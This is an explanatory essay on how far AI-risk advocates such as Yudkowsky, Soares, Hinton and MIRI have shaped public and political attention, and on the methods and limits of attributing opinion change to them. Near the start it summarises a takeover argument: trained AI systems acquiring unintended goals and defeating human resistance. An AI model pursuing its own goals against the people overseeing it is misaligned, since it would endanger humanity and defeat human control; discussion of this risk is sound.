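# How far prominent advocates have shaped public and political attention to existential risk from AI

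## Who the advocates are and what they set out to change

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The main worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Since the 2010s, a small number of well-known people have used books, articles, open letters, interviews and meetings with politicians to urge the public and governments to take this possibility seriously. Politicians now discuss it far more than they did in 2014. It is harder to establish whether the campaigning caused this, because AI also became much more capable over the same years and would have drawn attention anyway.

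The bluntest version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) outlines and criticises it. Engineers build a modern AI system by running an optimisation algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, not by writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also tends to make it act as though it wants things, much as a chess program defends its queen. The resulting goals may not be the ones the engineers intended, and a system far more capable than any human could pursue them against human resistance and win. Kraus thinks this conclusion depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals (the "alignment" problem),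 whether a misaligned system really would defeat humanity, and what happens in the years before one exists. He adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, so one can reject Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence and still want governments to listen to them.

### The people and their methods

Yudkowsky has been involved the longest. In 2000 he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit now based in Berkeley, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He gave up that assumption, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. His pessimism is extreme even among advocates. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in The New York Times, opens with him telling the reporter that AI was 99.5 percent certain to kill him. Soares, a former Google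 engineer, is MIRI's president. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he has not paid into his retirement account for a decade and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Both men work mainly through essays, interviews and the book, and Soares also meets policymakers.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio bring scientific standing. They did much of the neural network research that led to today's AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. They have signed joint statements and spoken to journalists and officials. Hinton's estimates of the danger vary a good deal. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), quotes him giving 10 percent over twenty years as a reasonable figure for governments. It also quotes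 him in April 2024 putting the existential threat above 50 percent.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for organising open letters. By late 2026 the institute was also publishing an index of AI companies' safety practices, promoting a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and running a public campaign called "Protect What's Human".

Other advocates are insiders, current or recent employees of leading AI companies who warn about the companies' work. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists Hinton, who used to work at Google, with Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both formerly of OpenAI. Some have spoken out without resigning. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,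 publicly agreed with a departing colleague that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

Some advocates also build AI. Elon Musk has warned about AI for over a decade, and he also co-founded OpenAI and founded xAI.

### From 2014 to September 2026

In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that machines smarter than humans might escape human control. Musk recommended the book to his followers that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Two years later the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk against Bostrom's argument. In the published text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he named Hawking, Musk and many Silicon Valley investors among the people who found the argument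 persuasive. Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 early signatories, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio signed too, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). On 29 March Yudkowsky demanded far more than a pause in a TIME magazine article. At the start of May Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence CAIS statement: "Mitigating the risk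 of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Attention did not keep rising after that. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast episode with Soares from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, opens by observing that after the letters and the draft bills, most people "moved on" and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on 16 September 2025. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and issued a warning. It reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

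### Why MIRI turned to the public

For most of its existence, MIRI did technical research and spoke mainly to people who might do the same. Its staff also had a reason to keep quiet, since the prevailing view there had long been that talk of AI's potential power would only excite other people into building it faster. Gretta Duleba, who became MIRI's communications manager in 2023, described this view in a discussion beneath its leadership announcement that October.

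In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) says it began scaling back its alignment work around then. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

ChatGPT then changed MIRI's view of what the public could be persuaded to care about. MIRI wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that developments "like the release of ChatGPT" seemed to have shifted the Overton window, the range of positions people can take without being dismissed as cranks. In the leadership announcement three months earlier, Soares had written that "a heightened awareness of AI across-the-board" opened new political possibilities, but he did not name a product. MIRI wrote in a later recap that ChatGPT's success had sparked much of the conversation about AI risk after 2022.

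MIRI conceded this when it was about to stake its future on persuasion, but it did not give ChatGPT all the credit. In its January update, it also reported that Yudkowsky's TIME article and a February 2023 podcast interview with him were received surprisingly well, and that the public statements of Hinton and Bengio seemed "pivotal". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recalled a 2023 Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. All of this happened within about a year. MIRI's staff were reporting their impressions, and they did not separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the people talking about it.

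Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, added a dissent to the update. She expected more from influencing decision-makers inside AI companies and building agreement among researchers than from regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI also wanted the campaign to have spokespeople other than Yudkowsky, its most famous member. In its May communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that it was not trying to increase his personal fame, "quite the opposite", because demands on his time and energy were already a bottleneck. It wanted a short book for general readers as well.

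### What the advocates want

MIRI seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until researchers understand far better how to control it. If governments will not go that far yet, MIRI asks them to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

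Other advocates have asked for less. The signatories of the pause letter wanted a six-month pause. In his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said he had refused to sign because the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". The signatories of the CAIS statement committed themselves to no policy, which is presumably partly why the heads of three companies building advanced AI could sign it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger he described.

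These differences matter for judging results. If a legislature required AI companies to publish their safety plans, many people who signed the CAIS statement could call that progress. MIRI's staff fear that laws meant to keep humanity alive will be "ground down into ineffective compromises", and by their standard such a law might be close to worthless. They also do not treat publicity as an achievement in itself. "The end goal is not media coverage", MIRI (2025) wrote in a fundraising appeal after the book became a bestseller.

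### From reach to legislation

MIRI names policymakers and their staff as its main audience, then the advisers they trust, then the general public. It includes the public because elected politicians want to please their constituents, so "the more the general public calls for regulation, the more likely that regulation becomes". Advocacy aimed at the public has five steps, and it can succeed at any one and fail at the next: it has to reach people, make them concerned, make the issue salient to them, get politicians to speak about it, and lead to legislation.

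Reach is the number of people who encounter a message, measured by sales, views or coverage. It does not always produce concern, because people buy books they already agree with and watch interviews that leave them unmoved. They can also misunderstand the message. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Duleba, who had helped edit the draft, later called the wording a mistake because MIRI had not foreseen how readers would take it. A newer example is MIRI's advertising campaign of November 2026, which included a film meant for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) objected that the film neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill people, so newcomers would learn only that extinction is bad. Another user thought the film was fine,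 given how many people already distrust AI companies. Neither had data, and ticket sales would not show which of them was right.

Concern is the share of people who tell a pollster that they are worried about a risk, though the same person can be worried about twenty other things. Salience is how high people rank an issue against others, for example whether it is among their top two when they vote. Someone who is very worried about superintelligence will still vote on rent and hospital bills if those worry them slightly more, and a politician who knows this can safely do nothing about AI. Concern can therefore rise for years while salience stays near zero. Respondents who say they are worried about "AI" may also be thinking of jobs or children's use of chatbots rather than existential risk.

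Politicians' public statements are weak evidence that the public cares about existential risk from AI, and their silence is weak evidence that they don't care themselves. High salience gives lawmakers and officials a motive to speak, but they may address some other harm from AI or commit to nothing. Those who are concerned may also stay silent in public. Colleagues of Soares and Yudkowsky collected endorsements for the pair's 2025 book before it appeared, and MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* reported that many members of Congress, executive-branch officials and their staff had declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Politicians can also raise the risk when voters are not concerned about it. Schumer asked his question about doom at an invited forum, and advocates can brief a senator directly without changing voters' views.

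Getting politicians to talk about AI risk is a long way from getting legislation passed, which is the last step. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress, according to the anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's screen name). One congressman can do that alone, but a statute needs majorities in both chambers and normally a president's signature. AI regulation also has organised opponents. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, which investors and an OpenAI executive started in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, while rival groups that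 favour safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. Such spending can change which bills pass without changing public opinion.

Even a strict American law would not be enough to achieve MIRI's goal, because companies in other countries could continue unless their governments agreed to stop them too.

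## What it takes to show that an advocate changed opinion

Suppose pollsters find that concern about superintelligence rose by five points in the year after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. Crediting the book with all five points assumes that concern would otherwise have stayed flat. Without the book, it might still have risen by four points because AI systems improved that year. Or it might have risen by six, which would mean the book put off more people than it persuaded. Researchers call what would have happened without the advocacy the counterfactual. The book's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. Attribution, which means assigning a change in opinion or policy to a particular cause, therefore always involves estimating a counterfactual.

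To test a drug, medical researchers randomly choose half of a large group to receive it. The other half shows roughly what would have happened without it. But news of the pause letter spread through the whole United States at once, so there is no similar group to show what Americans would have thought without it.

### Four obstacles

Advocates campaign in the same months that AI companies launch products and those products cause incidents. OpenAI released GPT-4 about a week before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, so someone who began to worry in April 2023 may have been reacting to the letter, the model or both. As the political scientist Larry Bartels noted in *Messages Received* (1993), researchers usually cannot use national figures over time to separate the influence of the media from that of the events they report. The letter and the model may also have had their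 effect only in combination. If nobody would have noticed the letter without the new model, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

Audiences also select themselves. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before the release of a disaster film about abrupt climate change and again four weeks later. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a later account of the study, he reports that 83 percent of those who saw the film were concerned about global warming, against 72 percent of those who did not. But people who already worry about the climate are presumably more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz still found differences after adjusting for demographics and politics, though he could not adjust for traits he had not measured. Readers of a book about human extinction are probably even less typical than the audience of a summer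 blockbuster.

A third difficulty is that advocates have good reason to speak when people are already listening. MIRI turned to the public after ChatGPT's release led its staff to think the public might be receptive. Editors also favor such moments, since an article about the end of humanity is easier to sell when readers are already curious about AI. Advocacy and public concern would therefore rise together even if the advocacy had no effect.

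Finally, advocates may have much of their effect indirectly, through journalists and politicians. Most Americans who know of the CAIS statement probably heard about it that way. If news coverage of a book worried its readers and non-readers equally, comparing the two groups would show no effect, however large the real one was. Self-selection usually makes the same comparison overstate the book's effect, and researchers rarely know which error is larger.

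### Comparing polls over time

The best-studied precedent is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. An estimated 80 million to 100 million people watched it. Antinuclear groups hoped it would revive their campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and conservatives denounced it as propaganda. Social scientists ran dozens of studies of its effects.

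The weakest way to measure such effects is to compare one poll from before with one from after. This works only if nothing else would have changed people's answers in between. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell 2023) reports the results of a question that was asked in several polls for TIME magazine with the same wording. In June 1983, 51 percent of respondents said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. In December, less than three weeks after the broadcast of the television film *The Day After*, 60 percent did. Someone who had only those two polls would conclude that the film caused the nine-point rise.

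Another poll, taken in late September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, stood at 59 percent. Eight of the nine points therefore came before the broadcast, and the last is well within sampling error. For a December poll of 1,019 registered voters, TIME gave a margin of 4.5 points for comparisons with earlier polls. Even that last point could not be attributed to the film alone, because the astronomer Carl Sagan had published his warning about "nuclear winter" in a mass-circulation magazine on 30 October.

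The film may still have affected worry. Without it, worry might have fallen back to 55 percent as people forgot about the airliner, and three polls cannot rule that out.

An interrupted time series is a more careful version of the same idea. The researcher takes many measurements before the event, projects their trend forward and checks whether later measurements depart from it. This assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the projection is worthless if it rests on too few measurements. A straight line through the June and September polls, for example, predicts about 66 percent for December, so the film appears to have reduced worry by six points, but two polls are too few to support that conclusion.

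More polls with the same wording would fix this problem, but not others. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) lists seasonal patterns, the tendency of each measurement to resemble the previous one, and other causes that change over time. A long series of monthly polls can show that concern about AI jumped in a certain month, but if a product launch and an open letter both fell in that month, the polls cannot separate their effects.

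### Interviews on either side of a surprise

Muñoz and colleagues examine a design that covers a much shorter period. Pollsters often need days or weeks to finish a survey. If something unexpected happens during that time, researchers can compare the people who answered just before it with those who answered just after. Other things have less time to change, and respondents did not choose whether to answer before or after the event.

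The design depends on two assumptions. One is that the date of the interview affects people's answers only through the event. Muñoz and colleagues describe several ways in which this can fail:

- Something else may happen at the same time. The 2016 terrorist attack in Nice took place during Bastille Day celebrations, so a change in political attitudes could reflect either.
- The event sets off reactions. After an insider resigns from an AI company, the company replies and politicians comment, and the survey measures the effect of all this together.
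- Someone may have picked the date. A newspaper can hold back a scandal until it will do the most damage. An insider can likewise resign when AI is already in the news, and then the resignation surprises the public without being independent of the public's mood.
- People may see the event coming. A publisher announces a book months ahead, and interviews and reviews start before it is on sale, so the "before" group has already met the message.

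The other assumption, which often fails, is that the people who answered early resemble those who answered late. In 18 of the 21 countries in one round of the European Social Survey, people whom interviewers had to contact more times were interviewed significantly later. Those who answered early were older, less educated and less likely to have a job. Researchers can adjust for such differences if they have recorded them. Adjusting is harder if the event itself changes who is willing to talk to a pollster.

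Some respondents will also never have heard of the event, which is a much bigger problem when the event is an essay on AI than when it is a terrorist attack. Splitting one survey in two leaves fewer people in each group, so modest effects are easy to miss.

False positives are also common. In *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, Frese (2026) ran the standard analysis more than 45 million times on surveys from 40 countries, using dates when no relevant event had occurred. A sound method should produce a false positive in about 5 percent of such tests, but this one did so more than twice as often. A single published result from this method with a p-value just under the usual threshold is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

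### What the film changed

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, came close to this design. They telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views on armaments and nuclear war barely changed. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose policies the film's admirers mostly opposed. William Adams, a co-author, got a similar result four years later with *Amerika*, an ABC series about life under Soviet occupation. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 45 percent of the sample thought military spending was too high before the series, and 42 percent of viewers did afterwards.

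Surveying people just a few hours apart almost eliminates the chance that other events explain a change in their opinions. But ABC had promoted *The Day After* for months, and people surveyed by telephone early that evening, before the broadcast, had already lived through the controversy. The survey could therefore measure only what the broadcast added to the effect of that controversy.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households earlier, two weeks before the film, and questioned the same people again afterwards. This time there were substantial changes. Nuclear war was more salient, and people were gloomier about their chances of surviving one and felt less able to prevent it, yet more of them intended to do something about it. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would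 have missed them.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different periods and mostly different attitudes. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the research and concluded that the film mainly made nuclear war more salient, apparently because of the surrounding media coverage, and that this effect faded within several weeks. Powell cites a December 1983 poll in which 18 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's top concern, compared with an average of 9 percent over the year. Even then, 52 percent named the economy.

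Fiske found no measurable effect on opinions about policy in study after study, perhaps partly because about 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, which left few people to persuade. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, told GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that the film caused a "nominal shift" in public opinion. That seems fair for opinions on policy, but too dismissive of the film's effect on what people thought and felt in the following weeks.

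### Randomised exposure

The strongest design for measuring persuasion is an experiment. A researcher randomly assigns some people to see an article or film about AI risk and others to see something unrelated. The two groups then differ beforehand only by chance, and they live through the same product launches and news stories. This removes the effects of self-selection and of the advocate's choice of timing.

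The researcher still has to assume that people read what they receive, that the comparison group doesn't meet the message elsewhere, and that similar people drop out of each group. Those assumptions are fairly easy to check. The harder problem is that the experiment measures only how a text affects people who have agreed to read it for a study, often within minutes, and most people care about a broader question. The salience of nuclear war faded within weeks of *The Day After*, which a questionnaire at the end of the film would not have revealed. Real audiences also bring expectations. Fiske describes an experiment suggesting that the publicity made the film more upsetting because people expected it to upset them.

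An experiment can show that a message persuades people who encounter it, but whether it changed national opinion depends on how many people encountered it and in what form.

### Process tracing

These methods all need a comparison group, so they can't explain why a particular senator introduced a particular bill. For a single event like this, researchers use process tracing. They list the rival explanations, work out which steps each one requires, and look for evidence of those steps in dated documents and interviews.

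Suppose a senator publishes an AI bill a month after reading the 2025 book. If the book prompted the bill, her staff should have started drafting it after she read the book. A draft from the previous spring would rule that out. Finding the book's arguments in the staff's notes would support the explanation, but only to the extent that we wouldn't expect to find them there under rival explanations. For example, a lobbyist who had never read the book could have supplied the same arguments.

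President Reagan saw *The Day After* in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", according to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Powell thinks the film started Reagan's political conversion, and cites a telegram in which Reagan told the director, Nicholas Meyer, that the film had played a part.

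Reagan's diary is good evidence of his mood, because he wrote it privately and at the time, but it is weak evidence that he changed his mind. He wrote that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to ensure that there was never a nuclear war, which a committed supporter of the arms build-up could also have written. The telegram would have been much stronger evidence, but Meyer said in 2010 that it was a myth. Other causes could also have intervened during the four years, including Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

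Tracing a process this way depends on a reasonably complete record and reasonably honest witnesses. Private briefings leave few documents, and people's memories of why they changed their minds tend to become less accurate with retelling.

### Judging the advocates instead

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubt that formal methods can show that an advocate changed opinion. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they argue that the tools for evaluating a job-training class are "almost wholly unhelpful" for advocacy. An issue can stall for decades and then move suddenly, opponents learn to counter tactics that used to work, and one group often benefits from another's efforts.

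Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns for legislation around 2010, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade system to limit carbon emissions. Both had years of policy work, broad coalitions and a great deal of money behind them. The climate campaign also had Al Gore's Oscar-winning film, *An Inconvenient Truth*. Congress passed health care reform, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". An evaluator who had studied only health care could have drawn up a list of winning tactics without noticing that the climate campaigners had used most of them. Big Think reported that polls showed very little change in public opinion after Gore's film premiered, although people who were already concerned felt more strongly.

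Teles and Schmitt recommend evaluating advocates over many years rather than evaluating individual campaigns. Their ideal evaluator works like an intelligence analyst, asking around about which groups officials listen to and allowing for the bias of every source, since "all advocates have profound incentives to overstate their own importance". A later article in the same journal treats their view as one side of a debate over whether advocacy can be evaluated with objective evidence.

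Their advice suits donors deciding whom to fund next. It is less useful for finding out whether a particular book or letter changed anything, and an outsider cannot check an evaluator's trained judgment. But their warning about advocates' own accounts applies directly to MIRI, whose staff are a main source on how well the public received Yudkowsky's article and interviews in 2023.

### How far a book's readers can move a poll

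A short calculation shows why national polls are a poor instrument for judging a book. It rests on four assumptions:

- *Readers:* 300,000 American adults read the book. This is a round number for illustration, not a sales figure.
- *Population:* there are 260 million American adults.
- *Effect:* reading the book makes each reader 20 percentage points likelier to be concerned. This is generous, because many readers will have been concerned already.
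- *No spillover:* the readers influence nobody else.

Twenty percent of 300,000 readers is 60,000 people concerned because of the book, or 0.023 percent of 260 million, so national concern rises by about 0.02 percentage points. Even if the book had turned every reader from unconcerned to concerned, the rise would be only about 0.12 points.

Ordinary polls are too imprecise to detect the book's effect. If two polls each question 1,100 randomly selected adults, and about half of adults are concerned, the standard error of the difference between the polls is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,100), or about 2.1 points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points, so even if opinion hasn't changed, the two polls will differ by no more than that 19 times out of 20. The book's effect is about 180 times smaller than this margin. For the margin to be as small as the effect, each poll would have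 to question more than 30 million people.

Shifting national concern by one percentage point means changing the minds of 2.6 million adults. If concern among an advocate's readers shifts by 20 points, that would take 13 million readers, and the two polls would still be unlikely to detect the change. A national shift as large as the margin of error would take more than 50 million readers.

Leiserowitz reports that about 10 percent of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, and that viewers were 11 percentage points more likely than non-viewers to be concerned about global warming. Even if the film caused that entire gap, it raised national concern by only about 1.1 points. Leiserowitz calls this social impact "at scale", which is reasonable for a change in perhaps three million people, but he grants that one film may not be enough to change public opinion as a whole.

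A flat poll after a book's publication is therefore almost no evidence about whether the book persuaded its readers, and a rise of several points cannot have come from its readers alone. *The Day After* was different because it reached roughly 40 percent of the population in one night. If it had shifted opinion among viewers by 20 points, the national figure would have risen by about 8 points, and ordinary polls would probably have caught that. Researchers found no change in views on nuclear policy, which is evidence that the film had not changed them much.

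### Influence through the press and officials

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that readers influence nobody else. Suppose a few of the 300,000 are journalists and television producers, and their coverage reaches 130 million adults and makes each of them one percentage point more likely to be concerned. That adds 1.3 million concerned people, more than twenty times as many as the book produced, and raises national concern by half a point. Two polls still could not detect that rise, but they might detect the combined effect of years of such coverage if it lasted. Schofield and Pavelchak's non-viewers suggest that coverage can affect people who never see the original, but their interest in nuclear war faded quickly, which suggests that the effect often doesn't last. News organisations also run more stories about AI whenever a company releases a striking new product, so it is again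 hard to separate the advocate's effect from that of events.

Officials also matter because they can act without any change in public opinion. If a book persuaded twenty of the 535 voting members of Congress, including the chair of an important committee, it could change a law without shifting any national poll. Persuading an adviser who writes a president's briefing could have a similar effect. To find this kind of influence, researchers have to look at who met whom, what the early drafts contained and what officials said before and after.

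Influence on important people is also easy to claim. An advocate whose book did not change poll results can always reply that it reached the people who matter, and nobody can disprove this without dated records.

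## Sales, press coverage and audience size

Reaching an audience is the first step from advocacy to legislation, and the easiest to measure. Publishers count copies sold, cinemas count tickets and YouTube counts views. However, many of the figures for AI risk come from people who want them to be high, and most do not measure how many people took in the message.

### The book on the bestseller lists

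MIRI reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. The newspaper publishes several nonfiction lists, and according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the book was seventh on the combined print and e-book list and eighth on the hardcover list.

MIRI's staff had worked for that rank by encouraging pre-orders, which count towards the first-week sales that determine a book's rank. Pre-orders also influence how many copies the publisher prints, and therefore how much stock shops hold and how prominently they display it. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, posted four months before publication, Soares asked the forum's readers to order early. His publishers had told him that 10,000 pre-orders would give the book a good chance of making the list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 "would be a big deal".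 He also offered to advise people with large social media followings on when to post. Another MIRI employee made a personal appeal in *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Authors often seek pre-orders, but this makes rank a poor measure of public interest. Pre-orders concentrate months of demand in one week, so a book with organised supporters ranks higher than one that sells the same number of copies steadily. The supporters in this case also least needed persuading. Soares warned LessWrong regulars that the content "won't come as a shock" to them. Other books can rank higher on the same lists without changing a national debate. The Nerd Reich, an attack on Silicon Valley's politics, entered the hardcover list at number 3 in August 2026, and its first-time author also thanked readers for pre-ordering.

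Soares wanted the rank mainly because he expected it to bring in more readers. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked what the rank meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. Another replied that bookshops consider the list when they choose what to stock.

In its account of the book's success, MIRI gives the book's rank but not the number of copies sold. It does say that producing and promoting the book cost far more than the book earned. Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold*, a play-money forecasting market that opened before publication, gives a rough idea of sales. Traders gave a 78 percent chance to worldwide first-year sales of between 20,000 and 99,999 copies, and 18 percent to between 100,000 and 499,999. The site's "expected" figure of 201,991 copies is misleading because it is an average, and outcomes above half a million copies add about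 80,000 to it even though traders gave them a combined chance of only 4 percent. One trader estimated, without citing a source, that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* each sold about 50,000 to 100,000 copies in their first year.

These are guesses, and the number of copies can differ from the number of readers because people borrow books and leave others unread. Still, they suggest that the earlier calculation's assumption of 300,000 American readers was generous, and even that many would hardly have changed the results of a national poll.

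### Reviews and interviews

Press coverage of a book reaches far more people than the book itself. MIRI lists reviews or discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Guardian, Business Insider, The Times, Bloomberg and The Conversation, and places on best-of-the-year lists from The New Yorker and Audible. The publisher's description also includes best-of-the-year lists from The Guardian and Booklist, a magazine for librarians.

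Reviews varied widely, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who admires the book, collected many of them during launch week in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. The New York Times's reviewer complained that the authors had not defined their terms. Steven Adler, who writes about AI safety, replied that they define superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. The journalist Matthew Yglesias recommended the book, though he doubted superintelligence was close and did not believe the odds of survival were near zero. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI, agreed with the message but found the prose painful.

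The Guardian's reviewer, in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), pointed out that many predictions of catastrophe have failed, including Yudkowsky's old prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But the reviewer conceded that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

A hostile review may increase the book's reach nearly as much as a friendly one. Anyone who sees the headline learns that two researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone, because that is more or less the book's title. The book also gave opponents something specific to attack. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community had no standard argument to respond to, and chose this book as the closest to one.

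Interviews probably reached more people than the book did. Yudkowsky spoke to the news site Semafor before publication (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). MIRI's list of favourite appearances includes interviews with the YouTuber Hank Green, on the political show *Breaking Points*, and on the podcasts of Ezra Klein and Sam Harris. MIRI puts the total at "millions of views", which counts someone who watched three interviews three times. Some of the audience already knew the subject. When Jon Bateman interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment's podcast, he introduced the book as one that everyone "in the AI world" was debating.

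The publicity crossed political lines. The book's endorsers included Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the "War Room" broadcast. It also continued well after the launch. In February 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) hosted Soares for a talk about the book at the University of Texas. By that summer, MIRI had reported editions in seven other languages, an opinion article in The Hill, a Fox News segment with its chief executive, and an interview with Soares on the left-wing British outlet Novara Media.

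### Whether the press now mentions the danger routinely

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI wrote that mainstream reporting on AI companies now routinely mentions rogue superintelligence. This is a stronger claim than saying that the book got good publicity. If it is true, people who never look for material about existential risk now come across the idea while reading about share prices and new products.

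MIRI gave no count to support this claim. Reviews of the book cannot support it either, because a reviewer has to mention the book's subject. A fair test would compare random samples of articles about AI companies from an ordinary month before the book came out and an ordinary month after, to see what share mention the possibility of AI escaping human control. The share matters more than the number because news organisations publish more about AI every year, so such articles could double in number while making up a smaller share of AI coverage.

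Google Trends shows search interest in a term relative to its peak, so it can indicate how fast interest faded after the pause letter or the book launch, but not how many people were interested.

The coverage of September 2026 is the most striking evidence that large news organisations will put extinction in a headline. Two days after Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in Axios, in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, that AI was underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. On 11 September the news agency AFP published an explainer, *Doomsday tech* (2026), subtitled with the question of whether AI could really kill us all. The next day the Hindustan Times published *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026), about worries boiling over at the office and the dinner table. At the end of the month CNN published Shammas's *Parents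 confront a new fear* (2026), which opened with a mother who came across AI insiders' warnings of extinction on social media while walking home from her children's school.

Five or six articles are too few to show how often the press covers the danger. They do show that the attention lasted more than two weeks, but they appeared nine months after MIRI made its claim and followed a sensational resignation. News organisations also covered the pause letter and the CAIS statement heavily in 2023, but Soares's podcast interviewers later observed that most people had moved on. Coverage would be routine if journalists raised the danger without an event such as a resignation to prompt them. MIRI may well be right that they do so more than they used to, but its evidence is the impression of people who were looking for such mentions and raising money at the time.

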